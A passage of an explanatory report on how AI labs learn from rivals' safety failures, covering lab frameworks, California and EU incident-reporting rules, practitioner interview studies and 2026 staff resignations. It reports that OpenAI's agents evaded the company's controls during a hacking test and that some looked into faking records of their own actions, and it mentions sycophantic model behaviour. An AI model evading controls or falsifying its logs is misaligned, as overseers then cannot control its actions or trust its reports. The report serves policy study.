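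Anthropic's policy was less specific. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automated research, but none deals directly with hacking. In February 2026, the company set a goal of keeping central records of all its important AI development work and using AI to search them for worrying behavior. It carried out a similar search that summer, so the earlier planning may have made it easier to react to OpenAI's news.

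Legal requirements have since filled one of the gaps. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices met the requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The framework has risk levels for hacking, weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation," the same four risks that the EU's code names. Manipulation is closely related to persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. Google DeepMind has also added manipulation to its framework. The sycophancy scandal might have influenced both companies, but the EU's code is a simpler explanation.

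### Incident reports as a way to share lessons

The same laws require labs to report some failures to a government, which could then warn other labs. In California, a developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must notify a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to the law's text on CounselStack. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

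Few of the failures that made news would count as reportable incidents under the law, and sycophancy clearly would not. The law defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Reportable incidents include actual harm from such a risk, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, according to the National Law Review.

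The Hugging Face attack is a harder case. It apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents did evade the company's controls, and some looked into faking records of their own actions. But deception counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether that exclusion applies.

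California also collects information about dangers that haven't led to an incident. Large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries could be useful because the Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI.

Other labs will learn little from these reports for now. The state keeps individual reports out of public records. Starting on January 1, 2027, it must publish an anonymous annual summary that combines the incidents, according to ZwillGen. So the public has no official count for 2026, and a rival may wait many months to read about an incident without learning which lab had it or exactly how it happened. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. An annual summary couldn't have prompted a search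 that soon, although the state could warn other labs itself.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but is not due to take effect until January 2027. In the EU, companies that have signed the code of practice report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which does not routinely publish the reports. The code also lists past incidents and incident databases among the sources a company can use to identify its own models' risks. A company that follows this advice would look at its competitors' failures before releasing a model, even without a recent scandal.

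Most of what the public knows about the 2026 break-ins came from the labs' own posts, outside investigators and journalists. OpenAI has since argued, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, that the Hugging Face attack and other misbehavior by its models showed a need for stronger safety and security standards across the industry.

### What practitioners say in interviews

Policies and announcements contain the reasons companies choose to publish, but researchers have also asked staff directly. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organizations on four continents. They asked what these organizations were doing, what was starting to change, and what an ideal future would look like.

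Organizations most often acted when outside forces such as the press or regulators pushed them to. Some had begun to look for problems before anyone complained. Interviewees hoped organizations would go further and have working procedures for anticipating risks. They also said that often nobody was clearly responsible for the work and it didn't count toward the usual measures of success, so some people did it voluntarily on top of their official jobs.

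The interviews support the view that publicity matters, but they don't show how much publicity about a competitor matters. Pressure from the press could come from stories about the organization itself or about another company. The interviews also predate ChatGPT, and most of the organizations were not the kind of lab that now publishes frontier safety frameworks.

Two later interview studies help explain why worried staff may not get their way. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people whose work involved AI ethics at technology companies. These workers struggled to get attention in companies focused on product launches and numerical targets. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they relied on, and those who raised concerns took a personal risk. A rival's scandal might give them a good argument for delaying a launch, but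 it would not change who makes the decision. OpenAI, for example, released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' doubts.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 practitioners for *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* about whether methods from older safety-critical industries could help, such as going through a system part by part and asking how each could fail. Practitioners saw value in this structure because their existing methods were inconsistent, but they expected it to be hard to use at the speed their companies worked. A method like this would help a lab learn from a rival's failure, because staff would regularly have an occasion to ask whether the same thing could happen to them.

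### Staff who resigned in 2026

Several people left the labs in 2026 and explained why in public. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had quit within about a week. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that staff there constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most." Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT and compared the company's direction to Facebook's.

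Two more people left AI labs after the summer's break-ins. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reported that he called the company's culture "broken." OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

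Like the interviews, these statements describe internal pressures that make careful work difficult, and Coxon's criticism of two competing labs suggests that the problem isn't limited to one company. They are much weaker evidence of how labs learn from each other, because the complaints are about advertising, culture and the general pace of development. None of the four is known for saying that a competitor's failure changed, or failed to change, a particular safety practice.

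People who resign in public are also not representative of staff. They are probably unhappier than colleagues who stay, and they left over the issues that mattered most to them. But those who stay are not neutral either, since many own shares in their employer. Some former employees can't speak freely. The Future of Life Institute criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Anthropic's policy is not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

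Staff who stay at a lab aren't necessarily satisfied. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety. On October 8 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading labs. If many do, staff interviewed at those labs later could seem less worried only because the most worried people have left.

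Confidential reports would include accounts from staff who neither resign nor talk to journalists. Anthropic lets staff anonymously report possible violations of its safety policy and must update its board on these reports every quarter. California protects some employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, and from 2027 its attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of their reports.
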